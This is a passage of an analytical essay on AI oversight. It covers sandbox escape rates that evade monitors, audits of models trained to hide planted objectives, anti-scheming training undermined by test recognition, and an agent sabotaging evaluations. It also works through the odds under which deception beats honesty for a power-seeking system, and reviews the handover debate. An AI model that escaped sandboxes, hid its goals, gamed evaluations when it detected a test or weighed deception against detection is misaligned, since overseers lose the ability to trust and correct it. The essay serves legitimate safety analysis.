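Monitors that see only actions are a poor substitute. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can reach, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. However, AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

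Losing written reasoning would also be bad in the open case. A model with nothing to hide might still design a tender template without writing down its reasoning, and officials would then never see the remark about patching. Keeping reasoning readable is therefore worth some effort even for someone who thinks scheming is unlikely.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit examines a whole model to find out what it is disposed to do. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up an auditing game with a known answer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to please the automated scoring systems used in AI training, including by catering to quirks the researchers had invented for those systems. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to admit its objective.

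Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective by searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and using prompts that got it to drop its usual role. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such audits easier to compare by building 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Each appeared in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour.

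With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58%. This tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models, but overall they did worse than the best prompt-only tools. A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

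These rates probably overstate how well the tools would do in a real audit, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and a real auditor wouldn't know which one that was. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but gave only modest gains with models that had learned from demonstrations. Nobody knows which kind of model a naturally misaligned one would resemble more.

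Audits can also catch behavior that a model isn't concealing. The investigator reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by talking with the models, because they displayed these behaviors in ordinary replies. It could presumably discover that a procurement system prefers patching roads, if it gave the system enough road tenders.

An investigator would have to think of the right tests, however. In one condition, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. The investigator then detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. It did slightly worse overall. People who audit only for treachery may well overlook an ordinary preference, such as one for cheap repairs.

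An audit also doesn't establish whether the behaviour is bad. The minister might learn from it that the system favours patching, but someone would still have to look at the roads and decide whether patching was a mistake. Audits would be more valuable where nobody knows the goal at all, as with the automated companies in Critch's story.

### Training against scheming, and models that recognise tests

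Developers can also try to train scheming away. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. They then gave OpenAI's models written rules against such actions and trained them to reason about the rules before acting.

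The training cut the share of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when Schoen and colleagues increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the test.

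Even complete success would not have helped the ministry much, since its system took no covert actions. The rule requiring the model to share its reasoning and intentions without being asked could have helped a little, because a system that followed it might have mentioned that the last official able to run a tender was about to retire.

Test recognition has become more common since. Researchers measure it in several ways, so the following figures don't form a single trend:

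| Model | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

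The Mythos Preview figure appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The last row comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The other four figures come from the assessment Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. For those four, an investigator examined each model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly signs of test awareness were connected to something the model did. Counting only written remarks would give too low a figure, because models don't always mention their suspicions that they are being tested, as Anthropic had already found with Mythos 5.

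Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment as low. It had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" earlier in the year, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but thinks such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call.

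It is hard to know how much test awareness should lower confidence in the rating. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The criticism is fair, because a model that notices a test and acts as it would have anyway is no cause for alarm, and Anthropic asks its models to do that. The 43% shows that awareness influenced choices, but it doesn't show whether the choices would have been worse without it.

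A system that openly pursues a bad measure is easier to test. The procurement system has no reason to behave differently in a test, so a trial with realistic tenders would reveal its preference for patching, though a few weeks of testing would not show what happens when a ministry relies on the system for five years. Test awareness may also distort results unrelated to lying, such as how often a model takes destructive shortcuts, so research on test awareness would help make those results more reliable too.

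### How much of the danger a detector could reach

A simple calculation shows how far the value of a detector depends on concealment. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous systems that conceal something and raises a false alarm for 1% of systems that conceal nothing. Suppose also that 60% of dangerous cases involve concealment. The detector then flags this share of all dangerous cases:

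0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.544, or 54.4%

The second part of the sum adds only 0.4 percentage points, all of them by chance, because the detector flags open but dangerous systems exactly as often as harmless ones. An alarm therefore doesn't help tell the two apart.

The result changes much more with the share of concealed cases than with the quality of the detector:

| Dangerous cases that involve concealment | Flagged if the detector catches 90% of them | Flagged if it catches 99% |
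|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| 90% | 81.1% | 89.2% |

When 60% of cases involve concealment, improving the detector from 90% to 99% raises the share of all cases flagged by 5.4 points. Suppose the ministry instead keeps the 90% detector and adds a tool that reads reasoning or audits behaviour, and together they flag 30% of the open cases. The total then rises to 66%, a gain of 11.6 points. The 30% is a guess, like the other figures, and a tool that looks for bad outcomes in honest reasoning could easily produce more false alarms than a lie detector. Still, the example shows why a mediocre tool for open cases can be worth more than a small improvement to an excellent lie detector.

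Researchers can't derive the 60% from experiments on detectors, because they usually create the deception themselves, by instructing a model to lie or by planting a secret objective. The share would also probably rise if developers gave up on detectors.

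## Published research programmes: how deception-centred agendas reply

Experiments on detectors can't show what share of dangerous AI systems will have something to hide, but organisations that work on deception have to guess at it. Apollo Research is the most useful one to examine because it first focused mainly on deceptive models and later gave some attention to open delegation.

Published plans sometimes reflect what researchers hope to sell as well as what they believe. Apollo Research sells software that monitors AI agents, and it predicted that AI safety would be a large market when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It therefore has a commercial reason to think that monitoring matters, though its arguments may still be right.

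### Apollo's original subject

In *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Apollo Research said it focused on deceptive alignment, "where models appear aligned but are not", which it considered one of the most important components of many extreme risk scenarios. On its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) still said it evaluated risks from deceptively aligned systems.

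Its work for AI companies has had the same focus. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises 16 assessments, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Nearly all tested for scheming, strategic deception, sabotage or deliberately poor test results. None of the summaries mentions how much authority users give a model or whether they could take it back. This omission is understandable in a test before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. But a model could do well in all of these assessments and still end up running the ministry's procurement.

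According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research has moved evaluations to second priority because they can't predict what the next generation of models will do. Its first priority is now a "science of scheming", the study of whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo is studying whether misalignment gets worse when developers reward models for succeeding at longer and longer tasks. It is also studying what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it thinks its overseers will check.

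This change makes the research more relevant to AI that gains power openly, because whether training produces bad preferences matters just as much if the models are frank about them.

Apollo's public case still centres on deception. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who three weeks earlier had opened a probe into OpenAI's handling of a cybersecurity test in which its agents had gone rogue (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Hobbhahn's statement, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), concentrates on scheming and warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. It also mentions that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That increase required no deception, because Anthropic chose to delegate the work and published the figure.

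### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's main practical demand is that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

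The point about procedures also applies if nobody is lying. Someone working inside a company could notice which decisions its staff have stopped checking and which jobs they can no longer do. So far, however, Apollo Research has designed embedded evaluation to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims about scheming (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in November. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their overseers, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. The team could answer all four questions without learning whether OpenAI's researchers could still evaluate a model by themselves.

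OpenAI may not have given Apollo enough access even for this narrower job. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too tight for a credible embedded assessment. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but according to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI has limited the job to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records and monitoring information. Apollo can at least publicly describe any constraints it meets.

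Finding out who approves which decisions requires much less access than investigating how a model acquired its goals, which weakens the case against giving evaluators another task.

### Apollo's paper on handoff

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of open delegation. It uses "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate their own research and development to AI agents, eventually including safety assessments and decisions to release models. This is narrower than handover as used so far, which covers a whole society's most consequential decisions.

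They divide the process into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents already do most of the work. As of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity per week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of between 50 and 100 million. People review about 50 of these, which is one flagged transcript in 2,000 and at most one in a million overall. Reviewing so few could be adequate if the monitors reliably chose the right 50, but Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the steps that lead from the flags to human review.

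People still make most of the important decisions. They set the general direction of research and approve large training runs and releases. "AI leads" means that agents complete most of a task while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The rise to 26% in AI-led work therefore doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions too, although Pistillo and colleagues take it as a sign that they are.

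Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human. If the waiting stayed the same, even an infinitely fast agent would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas halving the waiting would make it 1.67 times as fast with no improvement to the agent. A company that wants more speed will therefore look for people to remove from the process, whether or not any agent has misled it.

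Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about hidden misalignment. They describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a company unknowingly gives control of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent sabotages evaluations and passes its misalignment on to its successors, each more capable than the last.

Their proposed remedies also apply outside this scenario. They want a US government standards body to define what companies should report, such as how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Another measure is the time from an agent's action until a person repairs the damage. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another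 two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 per week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

Planting flaws tests whether reviewers are paying attention, and the test works equally well whether real flaws come from sabotage or honest error. These proposals may be the most valuable part of Apollo's published work for someone worried about open delegation, but they apply only to AI companies, not to the ministries and firms that use their products.

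### The AI companies and the UK government

Google DeepMind defines the scope of its own programme most explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer didn't intend, and a mistake as harm that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not be enough.

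Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave structural risks, such as gradual disempowerment, outside their plan, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. The harm from the procurement system would probably count as a mistake, since the system did what its operators asked and may not have detected that the roads were getting worse. Some of the plan's measures, such as restrictions on what a system can access, would still help.

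The UK's AISI defines its subject more broadly. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities to assess whether people will still be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. These abilities also help with failures that involve no deception. But the paper is about oversight, and an institution could oversee its AI system perfectly and still be unable to manage without it.

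OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that they could lose control of AI development. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people might become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Anthropic thinks misalignment could compound as models build their successors. Both companies rely heavily on alignment training and automated monitoring, which are also the main tools against scheming.

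It is less clear how deception-centred agendas would address power that people give to AI on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that OpenAI's Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied wanting to surrender control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right,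 handover is partly a policy dispute among people who are open about what they want, which deception detectors cannot settle.

### Five reasons to keep the focus on deception

Researchers who work on deception could defend their priorities in several ways. They have published some of these replies, while others are reconstructions from their writing.

| Reply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A misaligned system has reason to hide from watchful people | Documented, by Carlsmith and in Apollo's work on scheming |
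| People delegate on the basis of evidence, so someone must check the system's honesty first | Reconstructed from Apollo's case for embedded evaluators |
| AI will increasingly write the reports on outcomes | Partly documented: Pistillo and colleagues describe AI summarising evaluations, and the extension to outcome reports is a reconstruction |
| Tools that reveal goals help even if nobody lies | Reconstructed from Apollo's research on what models seek |
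| Scheming is urgent and tractable, and other institutions can handle delegation | Partly documented: Apollo calls its questions tractable, and Google DeepMind leaves structural risks outside its plan |

#### Misaligned systems have reason to hide

A system that pursues something people would refuse to allow has a reason to hide it. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke lists three requirements for scheming: the model pursues a goal, understands its situation, and can conclude that deception would serve the goal. Whether deception would serve the goal depends on what the model could get by being honest.

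Suppose an honest system has a 70% chance of receiving the authority it asks for. A deceptive system has a 90% chance if nobody detects the deception and no chance otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) If detectors catch a share d of deceptive systems, deception works with this probability:

0.9 × (1 − d)

Once detectors catch more than about 22% of deceptive systems, deception succeeds less than 70% of the time, and a system that cares only about gaining authority does better by asking honestly. If people become more careful and grant only 20% of honest requests, detectors would have to catch about 78% of deceptive systems to make honesty the better choice.

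A detector can therefore be valuable without ever raising an alarm, because it deters lying. But a system that gives up lying may ask for power instead, and then people are safe only if they refuse. The example also shows a risk in moving money from detectors to limits on authority. Limits give misaligned systems a reason to hide, so strict limits make detectors more necessary.

The reply doesn't cover systems like the ministry's, which was given power without seeking it. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) deliberately leaves out such cases, which is reasonable for a map of scheming. It includes only systems with a propensity to scheme, and only routes on which the AI itself carries out the decisive actions, so it excludes the minister's decision to sign away control.

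#### Honesty has to come first

People who hand authority to an AI system usually have reasons, such as two years of good recommendations. If the system faked that record, their consent was worthless. This suggests that researchers should find out whether systems are honest before anyone considers how much to delegate to them.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies are giving their agents more work even though they can't guarantee that the agents are aligned. One company leader they quote admits that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". The companies evidently delegate because the agents get so much done.

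People might also delegate faster to a system that passes an honesty check. Suppose passing halves the chance that a system is dangerous but leads people to give it three times as much authority. The expected authority held by dangerous systems then rises by half. The minister waited two years before letting the system award small contracts, but might have waited only one if a respected evaluator had correctly certified that it never lied, even though its objective would still have been bad.

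Evaluators should still run the check, because a dishonest system with the same authority could do more damage. But they should be clear about what a pass means. Apollo's approach of testing specific claims could help. Evaluators could ask a company to add a claim about its own independence, for example that its staff can complete a safety evaluation without AI, and then watch the staff try.

#### AI will write the outcome reports

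Deception still matters when a system is judged by its results rather than by what it says about itself, because AI systems increasingly collect and summarise those results. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents already create test data for other models and summarise, filter and analyse evaluation findings. If an AI system also writes a ministry's annual report on the roads, the minister needs to know whether the report is true.

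This reply is largely right, and it gives people who expect open delegation a good reason to keep funding honesty research. A lie detector would help catch invented figures, but not a report that buries the road surveys in an appendix.

People can often also protect themselves more simply, by collecting a little evidence without AI. Suppose the report lists 95% of repaired roads as being in good condition, but only 80% are. Engineers who inspect 60 roads chosen at random should expect to find about 12 bad ones instead of the 3 that the report implies. They would discover the problem whether the report was a lie, a mistake or an accurate answer to a badly chosen question. Spot-checking whether a research programme is heading in a sensible direction is much harder than inspecting roads, and people may then have little to go on except what AI systems tell them.

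#### Tools that reveal goals help even without lies

Research on scheming can produce tools that uncover motives as well as falsehoods. Apollo has studied reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader will reward. Visible misbehaviour has been declining in frontier models, which could mean that they are better aligned or that they are better at pleasing the grader. Apollo found, in a study summarised in *Scheming research*, that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models increases reward-seeking. Its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as training continues.

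A reward-seeking model doesn't need to lie to anyone. The ministry might have chosen the published measure more carefully if it had known that its system would pursue that measure regardless of the consequences.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that methods for reading a model's internals are unlikely to give high confidence that a very capable system isn't deceiving people. The methods are imprecise, and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda also doubts that studying only the model's outputs would be reliable enough, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

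If Nanda is right, the reply that honesty has to come first is hard to defend, because a company can't rely on a check that might miss deception to decide when it is safe to delegate. It doesn't follow that deception is rare, that open delegation is the greater danger or that funders should abandon interpretability. The criticism also matters less for systems that aren't hiding anything. Auditors can warn the ministry once they find one goal it would dislike, in a system that isn't trying to stop them, which is easier than clearing a possible schemer by showing that no hidden goal exists anywhere in the model.

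The tools can't make anyone care. The ministry published its measure on its website for five years, and nobody objected until the roads were bad.

#### Other institutions can handle delegation

Apollo's May 2026 update called the open questions about oversight gaming far more tractable than a year earlier, because researchers now have naturally occurring examples to study. The work is also urgent, since AI companies expect to fully automate their research in 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Perhaps experts on scheming should keep doing what they do well, while governments, courts and regulators decide how much authority AI should have. This view is consistent with the boundary that Shah and colleagues draw around structural risks.

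Specialisation is sensible, because a researcher who can read a model's activations may know nothing useful about procurement law. But the other institutions lack the information they would need. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

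Some of the missing work is also technical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that guidelines tell users to check what agents produce, but the agents give them almost no way to do this. They argue that extended use of automation also erodes overseers' skills. They want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as equal in importance to the agents' capability. A parliament can demand this, but developers would have to do the technical work.

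Apollo's behaviour also counts against the reply. Its governance team planned to spend much of 2026 on handoff, and the resulting paper calls on the government to act because policymakers can't see what is happening. Apollo was founded to study deception, but it evidently doesn't believe that others already have delegation under control. Questions about delegation might also become more tractable, as those about scheming did, if researchers had more examples of delegation to study. Many of those examples are in company records that outsiders can't see.

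## Usage records and surveys: how much authority people hand over

People readily let AI systems do tasks without checking every step, but most Americans say they don't want AI to make society's major decisions. The first finding comes from records of what people do, mainly two studies of how they use Anthropic's Claude models. The second comes from polls, in which people answer questions about a future they haven't experienced.

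### Letting a coding agent work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The study uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude. The sample covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic could see each action only in isolation.

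Claude Code asks for permission before every action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of steadily growing trust, but adds that some users may be changing the default to suit their preferences. People who never trusted the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the later figure.

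Users who approve everything in advance may still be paying attention. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people check each action beforehand at first, and later let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which more goes wrong.

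Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% changed what the user was asking for. These users were mostly supervising how the agent did the job. The ministry's officials did the same when they overruled single recommendations, and they didn't learn from this that the measure itself was bad.

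Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when a system is unsure what its user wants, but the procurement system was not unsure, because the ministry had told it exactly what to optimise.

Most of the work people delegated was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and that users' growing trust and ambition may explain part of the rise. If so, people can hand over more authority to an unchanged model, and evaluators who test it before release won't see this.

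In the sample of single actions, about 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Counting actions can also hide the important ones. If an agent takes 200 reversible steps and then makes an irreversible payment, only about 0.5% of its actions are irreversible.

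Claude itself made these classifications from partial information. It couldn't tell whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later or whether some of the riskiest actions were only tests. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where users can often run a program to see if it works. People may be slower to trust an agent with work that is harder to check, or they may trust it just as quickly and notice fewer mistakes.

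A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that people used the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. That shows heavy reliance, but not how closely people supervise the tool. Both sets of records predate Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, so people may well delegate more now.

### Asking an AI what to say and do

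A message that ended a relationship is harder to undo than bad code. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website, using software that rates and groups conversations without showing them to the researchers.

They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or press them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't really hold that view. Or the person might understand the situation and care about the forest but, short of time, submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express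 their position.

Relying on a machine does not by itself meet this definition. Under it, someone who has GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars, and deferring to an adviser is harmless if the person's beliefs, judgements and actions stay sound. The definition also covers only one situation at a time, whereas gradual disempowerment lasts.

The researchers could seldom see what users believed or did afterwards, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower. Severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Rare events still add up when so many people use chatbots. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 was severe, there would be 400,000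 severe conversations every week. (The rate in this example is invented.)

Some users handed over a lot of authority. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. They apparently sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. In another group, users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

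A lie detector would have little to detect in many of these conversations, since a script for a text message isn't a claim about the world. It might do better where Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, if Claude didn't share that belief.

In feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower more often than to the average conversation. This result from Sharma and colleagues fits Oberman's model of an AI adviser, which assumes that people give higher ratings to an adviser they rely on. It doesn't establish that assumption, because only some users leave ratings, and people who are fond of Claude may both rely on it more and rate it more highly. A better test would follow the same people as their reliance grew.

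The ratings matter because developers use such preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who leaves feedback could explain it.

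### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have delegated more to AI than their customers have. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Agents therefore supply about 85% of the research organisation's combined effort, but that doesn't mean they lead 85% of its work.

In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff intervened less as the results improved, much as the minister did after two years of good recommendations. Other organisations may delegate more slowly, because Anthropic's staff know the system well and their employer sells it.

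### What the public says it wants

Pollsters have asked Americans about broader issues than coding sessions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026) published the Blue Rose results in late November in *Building an unpopular world*.

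| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The US government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% call it "extremely" or "very" important |
| Blue Rose, published November 2026 | Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Blue Rose | A future in which AI runs things | 67% view it negatively |
| Blue Rose | Living in a world under superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
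| Blue Rose | A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |

Answers depend on how pollsters word the question. Blue Rose's questions about human decisions and superintelligent rule seem to cover nearly the same thing, yet the results differ by nine points, and sampling error in a poll of this size is only about two points. For this reason, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the direction deserves more confidence than the exact percentages.

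Teslo is a critic of handover, but a neutral author probably wouldn't have found a majority in favour either. A bigger problem is that AP-NORC's question doesn't mention any drawback to keeping human control, and few people would call control unimportant if it had none. They might answer differently if asked to choose between an AI deciding their disability claim in a day and an official deciding it in six months.

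The polls in the table cover only Americans, and their questions are about society, not private life. Claude's usage records are better evidence about private life, though they come only from people who chose to consult a chatbot. The polls and the records don't necessarily conflict, because someone can tell a pollster that humans should make all major decisions and still ask Claude how to answer a text message, without thinking of that as a major decision.

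### The handover dispute of late 2026

Some people in AI safety think it could be right to hand society's major decisions over to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in an October 2026 essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander separates two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, holds that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best.

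Alexander describes several versions, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". In the boldest, "God", once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Supporters of giving AI more authority often compare it to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it can seem irrational or even unethical. The comparison works for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as driving, where everyone wants fewer crashes and anyone can count them. But a government also has to choose between goals, such as cheaper roads and better ones, and no safety record can show which choice is right.

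Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. People might live in comfort but no longer choose their civilisation's direction. Teslo also doubts that anyone could verify that an AI was benevolent. Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover.

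Teslo's estimate of support for handover in the AI safety community, mentioned earlier, covers only people outside the AI companies. She based it on a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco. She thinks the share is higher among the companies' core staff.

The doubt about verification matters most here. Alexander's condition is that the AI be aligned, so a handoverist who kept to it would never knowingly give power to a misaligned system, but could still do so by mistake. Better detectors might prevent this if the system was deceptive. But if it was honest, people would have to judge from its goals whether they could live with the results, and they might be satisfied too easily.

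Others expect handover without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he said that people in the industry share it because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his personal view, not OpenAI's.

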